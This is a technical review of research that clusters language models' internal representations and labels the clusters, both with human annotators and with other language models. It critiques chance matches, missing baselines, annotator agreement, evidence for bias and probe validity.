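A cluster may pass the 90% test by luck. Suppose that a share *p* of the words in the data are nouns, and that a cluster consists of *n* different words picked at random. The probability that at least 90% of them are nouns is

$$P=\sum_{k\ge 0.9n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 40% of the words are nouns, a cluster of two randomly chosen words matches the noun category with probability 0.4², or 16%. A five-word cluster can't include any non-nouns if it is to match, so the probability falls to 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A twenty-word cluster can include two non-nouns, but the probability is still about 1 in 200,000.

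| Different words in the cluster | 40% nouns | 60% nouns | 80% nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5% | 38% |
| 20 | 0.0005% | 0.4% | 21% |

These figures are for a single category, but a cluster can match any of them. If the words are 40% nouns, 20% verbs, 20% adjectives, 10% adverbs and 10% numbers, a random two-word cluster matches some part of speech 26% of the time. Casing, semantic tags and the other schemes add more ways to match. Hawasly and colleagues use a stricter rule, with more than five different words and θ at 0.95, which makes chance matches much rarer. In the same data, a cluster of six random words would match nouns only 0.4% of the time.

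Repeated words make chance matches more common than you would expect from the number of vectors. A cluster of 20 vectors might contain ten occurrences each of two words. If each word nearly always has the same tag, the first row of the table applies, not the last. In ConceptX, a cluster of average size must contain at least 25 different words, so chance can't explain much of the match rate for clusters that large. It could matter for smaller clusters, but the team does not report how the match rate varies with cluster size.

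The last column of the table shows that fairly large clusters can pass by chance when one category dominates the data. This may affect the results for code, because the data probably consist mostly of variable and function names once the frequent tokens that Sharma's team removed are gone. If nearly all the remaining tokens have the same syntactic label, nearly all clusters will align with it, however the model arranges its vectors. Chance can't explain every match, because the clusters matched 36 different tags. But 36 clusters would be enough to cover those tags, so the other 292 aligned clusters could have matched by chance.

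### Errors in the tags

The grammatical and semantic tags, except for the code labels, come from trained classifiers, which make mistakes. The ConceptX taggers had F1 scores between 94.9 (CCG) and 96.9 (chunks) when tested on annotated sentences. The part-of-speech tagger scored 96.7, so it gets roughly one word in thirty wrong.

If these errors were random, they would mainly cause small clusters to fail. A pure cluster of five nouns would pass only 85% of the time, since one wrong tag would make it fail. A pure cluster of 20 would pass 97% of the time at θ = 0.9 and 86% at θ = 0.95. For a cluster of 250, the effect would be negligible.

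Taggers tend to make similar mistakes on similar words. If a tagger mislabels an unusual type of name, a whole cluster of such names could get the same wrong tag and match the wrong category. The taggers were also built on BERT, one of the models under study. A BERT-based tagger is likely to give words with similar BERT vectors the same tag, even when it is wrong, which could inflate BERT's match rate. This inflation is probably small, because BERT-cased has the lowest match rate of the seven models for both parts of speech and semantic tags. Repeating the comparison with a tagger that doesn't use BERT would be a simple check.

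### The missing baselines

The table of chance matches assumes that clusters are random samples of words, which is unrealistic. Measuring the match rate on shuffled tags or on an untrained model would be a better test. Sajjad and colleagues report neither, and the main results of Dalvi and colleagues, Hawasly and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues don't include such a baseline.

Shuffling the tags while keeping the clusters shows how often clusters of those sizes would match a linguistic category by chance. If every occurrence gets a random tag, ten occurrences of "table" will have different tags, and the baseline will be too low. It is fairer to swap tags between words, so that all occurrences of "table" still share a tag. Even this baseline would probably be close to zero for large clusters, unless one category dominates.

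An untrained model is the harder test. Its weights are random, but its tokenizer is the same, and repeated words and shared word pieces still give it some structure. Any match rate it achieves comes from those sources, not from learning. *Perturbation* (2026), which studies how changing a model's treatment of one word affects its treatment of others, found that in untrained models the change carried over only between words with shared tokens. An untrained XLM-R might therefore produce many of the same n-gram clusters as the trained model. If so, XLM-R's 72.4% would be weaker evidence of learning than BERT's 47.2%.

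Related research shows that these controls are practical and that their results vary widely. In *Perturbation*, a score for how well representations separate morphological classes was 0.89 for a trained RoBERTa and 0.52, close to chance, for an untrained one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a concept's broader parent category can be decoded from a model's representations. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, accuracy was 0.84 with the correct parents and 0.018 with shuffled ones. The results depended almost entirely on training in the first case and on the correct parents in the second.

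In other studies the baseline accounted for most of the score. Specht and colleagues measured how much English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same clusters. Qwen3-8B scored 0.244 for real translations and 0.201 for randomly paired sentences, so most of the raw score did not depend on translation. *From Topic to Transition Structure* (2026) clustered passages from novels and applied a set of quality filters. When the passages first went through an untrained random network, 99 of 100 clusters still passed. Only a further check revealed that the network had imposed no meaningful structure, because each cluster drew almost evenly on nearly all the books.

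Newer studies of latent concepts have not filled the gap, partly because Yu and colleagues and Specht's team evaluate their clusters without matching them to existing tag sets. The controls for ConceptX would take comparatively little work, since shuffling tags requires no new clustering and testing an untrained model requires only one more run of the same pipeline.

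## Reading clusters that match no existing category

In the seven models that Sajjad and colleagues studied, automatic matching found no category in any scheme for between 28% and 56% of clusters. Someone has to read these clusters to find out what they contain. Dalvi and colleagues had people read a random sample of BERT's clusters, both matched and unmatched, and turned the results into a dataset called BERT ConceptNet.

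### How people read the clusters

Reading is slow, so the team drew 279 of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer and left the other layers to automatic matching. Three annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, alongside the sentences that the words came from. They answered two questions, each with yes, no or "don't know":

1. Is the cluster meaningful?
2. Does it form a meaningful group together with its sibling, the cluster it merges with next in the tree?

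An annotator who answered yes also had to label the group, either by reusing a label or by adding a new one to a list that started empty. Labels run from broad to narrow, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster can have several. For the second question, a cluster of American rock bands and a sibling cluster of British ones would together be labeled "rock bands". The team then settled any disagreements in a consolidation step.

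*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) describes the web platform for this work, which has the same name as the matching framework. The platform lets annotators look words up on Google and shows them any category that automatic matching has suggested. These suggestions save effort but may sway the annotators. The platform paper mentions six linguists, while the founding study mentions three annotators; perhaps three of the six read each cluster.

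The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters meaningful (87.1%). Because the sample was random, the share for the whole layer is probably within about four points of that. They answered the second question, whether a cluster and its sibling make a meaningful group, for only 187 clusters, presumably because the siblings of the rest had already split into several clusters. They judged the pair meaningful in 142 of those cases (75.9%).

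Both results are hard to interpret without a control. People are good at finding a theme in an arbitrary list of words, and almost any two clusters of names can be grouped as "names". The team could have mixed in groups of randomly chosen words and counted how often the annotators called those meaningful.

### How far the annotators agreed

If most answers are yes, two people will often agree by luck. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this:

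$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If two people each answered yes at random 87% of the time, they would agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). Dalvi and colleagues report 91.7% agreement on the first question, which gives a kappa of 0.61. On the second question, agreement was lower (82.1%) but kappa was higher (0.64), because the answers were more evenly divided and chance agreement was less likely. By a common rule of thumb, both values count as "substantial" agreement.

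However, the team calculated these figures by comparing each annotator with the consolidated answer, which itself came from the annotators, so agreement looks higher than it was between annotators. If everyone answered yes or no and the majority answer was used, an average agreement of 91.7% means that one annotator dissented on about a quarter of the clusters. Any two annotators would then have agreed on about 83% of clusters, for a kappa of roughly 0.2. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for the second question. The true values depend on how the team consolidated the answers, but the judgment of what is meaningful was probably more subjective than 0.61 suggests.

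### What the labels show

The annotators produced 174 labels, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic. (The appendix mentions 183, but its list adds up to 174.) Annotators were told to consider semantics first, syntax second and other properties last. Semantic categories can also be divided more finely, since there can be a label for every sport and country, but English has few parts of speech. The counts therefore don't show that BERT's last layer is mostly about meaning.

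Most clusters in the released dataset have more than one label, but this doesn't always mean that BERT combined several independent properties. A cluster of German surnames is labeled "title case", "proper noun", "person", "last name" and "Germany", but the first three labels follow almost automatically from "last name". The cluster of superlatives is similar, since most words ending in "-est" are superlative adjectives. A better example of a combination is a cluster of people's names that all begin a sentence, because names can occur anywhere in a sentence.

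Different clusters can also share a label. Four clusters are labelled simply as adverbs ending in "-ly", and three as land animals. Either the algorithm split these groups arbitrarily, or BERT distinguishes kinds of adverb or animal that the annotators didn't name. In the second case, a label can be correct without fully explaining its cluster.

Some labels fit only loosely. The examples for "land animal" include "Ants", "Bees" and "Leopard", but also "Jaws", "Paw" and "Sumatran". A cluster labelled "demonstration", under activism, contains "Ceasefire", "Cops" and "Counterfeiting". The label is one reader's summary of what these words share, which may be that they appear in headlines about conflict and crime.

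### Three kinds of unmatched cluster

Dalvi and colleagues divide the clusters that match no existing category into three kinds.

Some clusters mix known categories. One contains several forms of verbs, so it matches only a general verb category. Another mixes singular and plural nouns for food and plants. Sajjad and colleagues found similar mixtures, including one of place names and adjectives related to them, as "French" is to "France". That mixture is more interesting than the verb cluster because its members share a subject but belong to different word classes, so merging part-of-speech tags into broader ones would not produce it.

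Some clusters are meaningful but match no existing category. Dalvi's team give the example of a cluster of compound words. A reader can see what the words share, but none of the schemes the team tried has a category for compounds.

The team shows one cluster that they could not explain. Annotators judged 36 clusters in their sample to be not meaningful.

To measure how common mixtures are, Sajjad's team counted how many part-of-speech tags it takes to cover 90% of a cluster. The figures are percentages of all clusters, including those that match a category from another scheme:

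| Model | One tag | Two tags | Three tags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-cased | 13 | 11 | 14 | 38 |
| XLNet | 17 | 12 | 9 | 38 |
| BERT-uncased | 16 | 12 | 13 | 41 |
| RoBERTa | 18 | 13 | 11 | 42 |
| ALBERT | 17 | 13 | 15 | 45 |
| Multilingual BERT | 26 | 20 | 14 | 60 |
| XLM-R | 24 | 23 | 18 | 65 |

The team conclude that combinations of three categories explain a majority of clusters, but by these figures that is true only of the two multilingual models. For the other five, the total is between 42% and 52% even when six tags are allowed. Combinations are also easier to match by chance, because several tags together cover more of the words in the data.

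In models of code, Sharma and colleagues found "compositional" clusters that blend control flow, error handling and the use of variable names without fitting any one tag. They suggest that these clusters reflect higher-level abstractions, but they didn't test this, and K-means could also have failed to separate distinct concepts. Other unmatched clusters mostly fit an existing tag but include a few members that don't. Half of the CodeBERT clusters that matched no syntactic tag at a 95% threshold matched one at 85%.

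### What "novel" means

Both teams describe some of the unmatched clusters as novel concepts. Dalvi's examples include animals grouped by whether they live on land, live in the sea or fly, and athletes grouped by sport. Any reader would recognize these groupings, but the tag sets don't include them. Whether a cluster counts as novel therefore depends partly on which tag sets the researchers tried. The WordNet labels in these studies sort nouns into 26 broad senses, while the full database has many finer levels. If clusters were matched against those levels, fewer of the animal clusters might count as novel.

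Any unfamiliar concepts would be among the uninterpretable clusters, along with the algorithm's mistakes. To tell them apart, a researcher could check whether an uninterpretable cluster reappears with different text or a different clustering algorithm. A cluster that keeps reappearing would be a better candidate for an unfamiliar concept.

The familiar concepts are still informative, because they give researchers new properties to test, such as whether BERT separates baseball players from footballers.

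### Clusters that suggest bias

One of BERT's clusters, which the annotators labelled as feminine roles, groups "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It even includes "housekeeping" from a headline that praises welfare staff for good housekeeping without indicating anyone's gender. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT has learned from its training data to associate these jobs with women.

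Other clusters group names by origin. The name "Musa", from a list of footballers who received bookings, is in a cluster that the researchers associate with the Arab region, although nothing in the sentence indicates the player's origin. He is probably Ahmed Musa, a Nigerian who played in Moscow with the other men on the list, so BERT's vector apparently reflects the name's associations more than his identity.

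The evidence for the first cluster is weaker than its label implies. Nannies, maids, mothers and aunts are all found in households, so the cluster could be about domestic life rather than gender. Gender is a good explanation if "butler", "uncle" and "dad" are in a separate cluster of men, but a poor one if they are in this cluster too. The clusters of names are less ambiguous, but a model needs some knowledge of where names come from to understand ordinary text.

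Dalvi's team warn that a system that decides loans should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. The clusters show that such a system could have information about background, but not that it would use it. Later research on larger models suggests that a model can have this information without using it in its decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight recent models Chilean surnames and had them estimate the bearer's chances of having attended prestigious schools and universities. All eight gave higher estimates for surnames associated with the elite than for common ones, by 6 to 62 percentage points, although the smallest gap was not statistically significant. The models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid whose records were identical except for the name. For five models,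 any effect of an elite surname was negligible (within 0.1 standard deviations). The results for the other three were imprecise or borderline, with no consistent advantage for elite names.

Across the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this figure is weak evidence by itself. The results for individual models are more persuasive. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but its decisions barely changed with the surname. X measured associations through the models' answers, not clusters, so the comparison with BERT is indirect.

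A model that treats people equally in a simple test may not do so elsewhere. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, to a hiring task brought back race and gender biases of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) finds that a pretrained model's biases can carry over to the tasks people use it for. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the earlier evidence as mixed, with some studies of fine-tuned models finding weak links and some studies of prompting and summarization finding stronger ones.

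In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) studied whether a model's ability to recognise demographic groups can be separated from its stereotypes about them. They asked Google's Gemma-2-9B to assign a race or gender to names, which it did with 95% and 87% accuracy respectively, and to professions, where any strong preference is a stereotype. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that influenced these answers and switched them off. Some of these interventions reduced the stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names. A cluster of names by origin would resemble this ability to recognise names, so it is weak evidence of a stereotype. The cluster of feminine roles is closer to a stereotype because it links jobs to a gender.

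### Extending the labels to a million words

The annotated clusters hold relatively few examples of each concept, so Dalvi and colleagues searched 2 million additional news sentences for words that belonged in those clusters.

Their first attempt, assigning each word to the nearest centroid, was inaccurate. Clusters with irregular shapes or different widths can cause this. Suppose cluster A spreads evenly from 0 to 10 and cluster B from 11 to 12, so their centroids are 5 and 11.5. A new point at 9 belongs in A, but it is 4 away from A's centroid and only 2.5 from B's.

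The team's second attempt used logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a set of weights **w**<sub>k</sub> and an offset *b*<sub>k</sub> for each cluster *k*. The probability that a vector **x** belongs to cluster *k* is

$$p_k(\mathbf{x})=\frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_j}}$$

Like the nearest-centroid rule, this classifier draws straight boundaries between clusters, but it can put them where the data divide. In the example, it could learn a boundary between 10 and 11.

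On held-out data, 75% of the classifier's assignments were correct. To raise this precision, the team accepted an assignment only if its probability was at least 0.97, which left 997,195 labelled instances. If the new sentences were about as long as the original ones, they contained roughly 40 million tokens, so the team accepted assignments for about one in forty.

The paper doesn't give the precision at the 0.97 cut-off. The 75% figure may understate how accurate the labels are, because confusing two clusters of "-ly" adverbs counts as an error but doesn't change the label. But the classifier was trained only on annotated clusters. Most words in the news belong to none of them, and the classifier can reject such a word only by assigning it low confidence. Anyone using the dataset should check a sample by hand.

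The dataset is also uneven. Labels have 5,731 instances on average, but one cluster of "-ly" adverbs has 75,166, while a cluster of fictional characters has 114, drawn from five different words.

### Finding neurons for a narrow concept

The team used the new dataset to look for individual *neurons* (single numbers in BERT's vectors) that encode a concept. They compared the broad category "person", from the semantic tags, with the much narrower cluster of Muslim names. They trained a probe, ranked the neurons by their weight in the probe, and found the smallest set that was enough to recognise each concept. This took 74 neurons for "person" and 19 for Muslim names. The team take this as a sign that BERT has specialized neurons for very specific concepts, which could help with controlling a model or removing bias.

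The comparison favours the narrow concept. The 2,748 examples of Muslim names were already easy for a linear classifier to recognise, because one had selected them by accepting only those with a probability of at least 0.97. They include only 106 different words, so a random split would put many of the same names in both the training and test data. The negative examples were chosen at random, and many were probably not names at all, in which case the probe could rule them out largely by using neurons that respond to any name. The examples of "person", by contrast, came from a standard dataset that no classifier had filtered in this way. A fairer test would measure how well the probe distinguishes Muslim names from other names, using test names that were absent from the training data.

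## Naming clusters with a language model

People had read only a small sample of BERT's clusters, so researchers have since used a second language model to do much of the reading. They prompt it for a short label, giving it a cluster's words and sometimes the sentences they came from. The second model never receives the vectors, so its label is a guess about what the words share, based on its own language training.

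A good name describes the cluster's members but not most other words. "Proper nouns" describes a cluster of ice-hockey teams, but it describes a cluster of German towns equally well. A reader can check whether a name fits the members by looking at the list, but needs words from outside the cluster to check whether the name is specific enough.

### The first large trial

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, ran the first large trial, using ChatGPT to label clusters from hierarchical clustering. ChatGPT was given only the list of words in each cluster, whereas the people who had labelled BERT's clusters on Alam and colleagues' platform could also read the sentences containing those words.

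People then judged 269 of ChatGPT's labels and found 244 acceptable (91%) and 181 precise (67%), which is a stricter standard. An earlier version of the paper used "accurate" where the final one uses "precise". The two words aren't equivalent, because a label such as "names" can be accurate for a cluster of German surnames without being precise.

The judges rated ChatGPT's label as good as or better than the human one in 75.5% of cases. Because that figure includes ties, it doesn't show that ChatGPT's labels were usually better. The format may also have helped ChatGPT, since it could write a new phrase for every cluster, while the human labels came from a shared list of categories.

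Judging a label is also easier than producing one. Someone who has read "criminal activity" above a list of words notices the words that fit and can easily excuse the rest. The judges would have been less prone to this if they had first written their own label.

ChatGPT in 2023 was far weaker than today's models, so the 67% figure is mainly of historical interest. But some of ChatGPT's errors came from the prompt, and any model could make them.

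### Where the labels went wrong

ChatGPT tended to give thematic labels to clusters that had a grammatical basis. For example, a cluster might contain "scored", "tackled", "signed" and "resigned" because all four are past-tense verbs. "Sports actions" would be a plausible label, but it would miss the tense and fit "resigned" badly. Almost any list of content words has some theme, so asking a model to describe the words encourages a thematic label.

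This error could distort comparisons between layers. If a labelling model describes grammatical clusters by their topics, a layer that groups words mainly by grammar will appear to group them by meaning. Feldhus and Kopf ask more generally whether language models favour simple categories, such as city names, when they write descriptions, and miss relations such as subject-verb agreement.

Other errors occurred because the model wasn't shown the sentences the words came from. For example, BERT's clusters of percentages and of sums of money both consist of items like "2.4" and "9.6", so no model could tell them apart from the words alone.

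Content filters caused a third kind of failure, in which ChatGPT returned no usable label. A filter that reacts to words about religion, ethnicity or sex would tend to block labels for the clusters that matter most when looking for bias.

Mousi and colleagues repaired some of these failures by adding sentences or changing the prompt. These repairs show that the original prompt lacked information or was misleading, but not how the new prompt would affect labels that were already right. For example, a prompt that emphasizes grammar might change "ice-hockey teams" to "proper nouns". The prompt that Yu and colleagues used in 2024 to explain single predictions is more balanced, since it covers "semantic, structural, lexical and topical" relations.

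### Names for clusters that people could not interpret

ChatGPT also named 21 of 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable. The 26 clusters seem to come from the founding study, since adding them to its 243 meaningful clusters gives the 269 in the trial.

ChatGPT may have identified relations that the annotators didn't know, since its training text covers far more minor politicians, chemical compounds and football clubs than any three people have read about. But it can also write a fluent label for words with nothing in common. For example, it could label "harbour", "invoice", "Tuesday" and "captain" as "shipping", and a reader might well accept that.

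Mousi and colleagues don't report a control with random words, which the test with human annotators also lacked. In such a control, ChatGPT would also name random lists of words, and the judges would rate all the labels without knowing which came from real clusters. If judges accepted labels for half of the random lists, 21 or more acceptances out of 26 would occur by luck only about once in 800 trials. If they accepted 70%, that would happen about 16% of the time, and the 21 accepted labels would be weak evidence that the clusters mean anything.

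The random lists should resemble the clusters they replace. For example, a fair control for a cluster of 30 names is 30 names drawn at random, not 30 random words.

### A catalogue of 39,000 labelled concepts

Mousi and colleagues then labelled the clusters in every layer of five models: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT. QCRI, the Qatari research institute where they worked, distributes the result as *Transformers ConceptNet*. It contains 600 clusters for each of 13 layers per model (the 12 ordinary layers and the initial word vectors), or 39,000 in all. The clusters come from 2018 news, and each download includes the sentences as well as the labels. One cluster from layer 9 of ALBERT is labelled "Political Figures", and one from BERT's last layer is labelled "Geographic Locations in California".

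The 39,000 labels represent fewer than 39,000 concepts, because the same group of words can appear in several layers and models. At the trial's error rates, about 12,800 of the labels would be imprecise, including about 3,600 that would be unacceptable. The trial probably used only clusters from BERT's last layer, so the true numbers could be higher. Clusters in lower layers more often depend on spelling and word pieces, which a model that labels clusters by theme will tend to miss.

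The catalogue is most useful for searching. A researcher who wants to know whether XLNet groups Californian places can look for the label, open the cluster and read the sentences. If the label is wrong, the researcher loses a few minutes. Someone who counts labels to measure how much of a layer concerns politics would not notice the wrong ones, and should first check a sample by hand.

### Probes trained on the labels

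Mousi and colleagues also used the labelled clusters to train probes. This seems to address the long-standing criticism that probes can test only for categories someone has already annotated, since the clusters supply new and much narrower ones. The team reported each probe's selectivity as well as its accuracy.

High accuracy means little, however, if the clusters came from the same vectors that the probe classifies. The K-means rule shows why. A vector **x** goes to the cluster *k* whose centroid **μ**<sub>k</sub> is nearest, and the squared distance expands to

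$$\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_k\|^2=\|\mathbf{x}\|^2-2\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}+\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every cluster, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest value of

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}-\tfrac{1}{2}\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_k\|^2$$

K-means assigns each vector to its nearest centroid, which amounts to a linear classifier with the centroids as its weights. A linear probe can therefore reproduce K-means clusters perfectly, even if the vectors are random numbers and the clusters have no meaning.

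Mousi and colleagues used hierarchical clusters, which have less regular boundaries, so perfect accuracy isn't guaranteed. The founding study's classifier was wrong a quarter of the time, but it had to choose among all the annotated clusters. Separating one cluster from a random sample of other words is much easier, because most of those words lie far from that cluster.

Selectivity, the margin over a probe trained on random labels, doesn't solve the problem. Cluster labels are derived from the words' vectors and random labels are not, so selectivity would be high for any tight cluster, whether or not its members share a property.

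A probe gives new information when its labels come from a source other than the clustering. To test the cluster labelled "Geographic Locations in California", one could take a list of Californian towns, remove those already in the cluster, and check whether the probe accepts the rest and rejects towns in Oregon. If it does, the vectors encode something close to what the label describes. If it also accepts the Oregon towns, the label is too narrow.

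### Naming clusters of code

Sharma and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of human and machine labels in their 2025 study of code models. Senior computer science students with experience in Java labelled 500 clusters. The team then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label the same clusters.

The earliest prompts contained only tokens, because of limits on how much text the team could send. With these prompts, GPT-4o labelled `<` as an "Opening Bracket" in places where the symbol restricted the type of data a piece of code could hold. The team redesigned the prompt to include lines of code and worked examples from human-labelled clusters, and asked for a label, several semantic tags, and a description of one or two sentences. In one example, `returnBuffer` and `concatBuffer` get the label "Buffer Manipulation" and tags such as "String Concatenation", because the code uses both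 variables to build up text.

| Judgment of GPT-4o's labels with the new prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | 95.8% |
| Semantic tags better than the human ones | 83.2% |
| Syntactic label better than the human one | 38.4% |

The low figure for syntax doesn't mean that GPT-4o usually did worse, because the questionnaire also allowed the answer "same", and a label like "comma" for a cluster of commas is hard to improve on. The high figure for semantic tags partly depends on the question, which asked whether at least three tags were "really good and better" and so favored a model whose prompt required several tags.

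A single expert made these judgments, so it is unknown how far a second would have agreed. The team also don't report the acceptance rate for the old prompts, without which readers can't tell how much the redesign helped. The figures are for GPT-4o, but the team say they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to annotate the clusters in their main settings, so the 95.8% may not apply to those annotations.

The new prompt is meant to produce labels that describe the role tokens play, but one of its rules works against this by fixing the label of `(` as "Opening Parenthesis". If a code model had one cluster of parentheses that call functions and another of parentheses that group arithmetic, both would get the same label, and the catalogue would not show the difference between them.

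The first round of labelling produced 1,724 different labels, which the team reduced by hand to 43 standard tags. Most clusters fitted one of these, while 21 got the label "Unclear Behavioral Role". The 25 most common tags covered the vast majority of clusters in all three models (CodeBERT, UniXCoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite), and the team interprets this as strong agreement between the models. Some of that agreement comes from the short list, because clusters that differ in detail can share a tag when there are only 43 to choose from.

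Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the clusters survive small changes to the code, which matters because a name is of little use if its cluster disappears. They made edits intended to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables, and clustered the tokens again. They then paired each old cluster *A* with a new cluster *B* and measured the overlap:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

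Their *Cluster Sensitivity Index* is 1 minus the average overlap, so 0 means nothing changed. Renaming variables gave 0.32, and shuffling statements gave 0.47, the highest of any edit.

They report an average of 0.288, but this includes three results for fine-tuned models, two of which are exactly 0. The average for the edits alone is 0.31, which means that two clusters of equal size share about 82% of their members. Whether this counts as stable depends on how much K-means varies on unchanged code when it starts from different centroids, which they don't report.

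### Giving the labelling model more evidence

To label each cluster in Llama or Qwen, Specht and colleagues prompt Mistral-Small-24B with up to 20 of the cluster's most frequent tokens, four of the passages that precede them, and the ten tokens that the model under study most often predicts next. The predictions help with decoder models, whose vectors increasingly reflect the next word. For example, a cluster of "New", "Los" and "San" might look like word fragments without the predicted words "York", "Angeles" and "Francisco".

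Specht and colleagues prompt the labelling model for a name of two to six words and tell it to avoid vague answers such as "subwords". They also tell it to treat the predictions as secondary evidence in the first 40% of layers and to "weight them heavily" in the last 30%. This is sensible, but names from late layers will tend to describe predictions partly because of this instruction. Specht and colleagues avoid the problem when they count types of concept by using a separate prompt that contains neither the layer nor the cluster's name.

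That second prompt lets the labelling model answer "unclear", but it almost never did. It labelled 99.9% of Llama's clusters and 100% of Qwen's as semantic, syntactic or mixed. In the founding study, people rejected 13% of the clusters as not meaningful. Density-based clusters may well be cleaner, because the method discards tokens that don't fit. But the labelling model found a pattern in practically all of 20,000 clusters, so it may also be reporting patterns that aren't there. Testing it on a few hundred random groups of tokens would show whether it does.

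The naming prompt asks what the tokens have in common and gives no option to answer that they have nothing in common. Specht and colleagues call the resulting names "hypotheses for inspection" and don't use them in the clustering or the alignment scores, so a bad name can mislead a reader but can't change those results.

### Testing a name on words it was not based on

A stricter test hides some of a cluster's members from the labelling model. A second model, or a person, then gets only the name and has to pick out the hidden members from a mixture that includes other words. In this made-up example, the mixture contains 20 hidden members of a cluster of German towns and 20 towns from elsewhere in Europe:

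| Name | Hidden members accepted | Other towns accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place names | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| German towns | 19 | 2 | 92.5% |
| Towns in Bavaria | 8 | 0 | 70% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of members accepted and the share of other words rejected, so guessing gives 50%. "Place names" is true of every member but does no better than guessing here, while "Towns in Bavaria" is too narrow. The test also handles the 26 uninterpretable clusters, because a fluent name for a random list would fit the words it was based on but would not help identify the hidden ones.

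The hidden members have to be different words from those given to the labelling model, not further occurrences of the same words. If the other words in the test are chosen at random, "place names" would score almost as well as "German towns". The hardest test takes them from the sibling cluster in the tree, which contains the words most similar to the cluster's own by the clustering algorithm's measure.

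Researchers who cluster documents already use related tests:

- In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), annotators saw papers and journals from a cluster and chose its label from four, three of which belonged to randomly selected clusters. On 50 botany clusters, two annotators chose the same label 38 times.
- *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) describes a test that assigns papers to clusters using only the written descriptions, then compares the result with the original clusters. The score is the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether the same pairs of papers end up together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance.
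- The method in *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) gives a model both the label and the members of a cluster of mathematics problems, and asks which don't belong. The prompt includes the instruction "When in doubt, keep", so a problem that stays in the cluster has passed only a weak test.

Assigning every item to a cluster from the descriptions is probably the best of these tests for word clusters, because it penalises clusters that share a name. The founding study's four clusters of "-ly" adverbs would fail, and the researcher would then know either to merge them or to look for the difference. Asking a model for an overall verdict is less informative. The judge in *CALLIOPE* (2026) compares two complete clusterings and considers the grouping and the names together, so a poor result could come from the grouping or the names.

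Names are easier to test if they specify their limits. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) prompts a language model for a title and a description of what the category includes and excludes. That study clusters sentences from models' written reasoning, but such descriptions work for clusters of words too. For example, finding a river in a cluster named "German towns, but not rivers or regions" would weaken the case for that name.

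Work on individual neurons suggests that many automatic descriptions would do badly on demanding tests. Feldhus and Kopf describe how Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL and then predict, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, where 1 means the predicted and actual responses correlate perfectly. Neurons are a harder case than clusters because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and because the test requires predicting how strongly a neuron responds, not just whether it does.

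A high score doesn't prove that the model under study has learned the concept. Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Shared word pieces give even an untrained model some clusters. A cluster of words containing "anti" could therefore get a name that predicts its hidden members perfectly, even though training didn't produce the cluster.

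Human checks remain necessary because two language models may have learned the same associations. If both associate "harbour" with "shipping", one can predict the other's groupings even when neither has described the cluster correctly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system for tagging training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and includes a study with people to confirm that the concepts are "human-meaningful rather than merely LLM-fluent". People checking clusters of contextual representations would need to see the sentences as well as the words.

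## Which concepts appear at which layers

BERT's early layers mostly group words by spelling and general topic. Its middle and upper layers group them more by grammatical role and by what they mean in the sentence. Dalvi and colleagues found this by clustering each layer separately and counting how many clusters aligned with each linguistic category. Sajjad and colleagues made the same comparison for seven models and found similar trends in all but ALBERT.

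The comparison starts at the *embedding layer*, which comes before the other 12 layers. A vector there reflects a token and its position, but not the words around it.

| Category | Where BERT has the most aligned clusters | Explanation the researchers give |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams | embedding layer, then a steady fall | words that share a piece start with similar vectors |
| Suffixes | lower-middle layers | endings often carry grammatical information |
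| WordNet and LIWC | embedding and lower layers | these labels ignore context, as the earliest vectors do |
| Parts of speech, semantic tags, chunks, CCG | middle and higher layers | these labels depend on context, which builds up |
| Casing | higher layers | the clusters consist mostly of names |
| First word of a sentence | last layers only | none; the team found it unexpected |

For the context-dependent tags, Sajjad and colleagues place the peak at layers 8 to 10 in most models.

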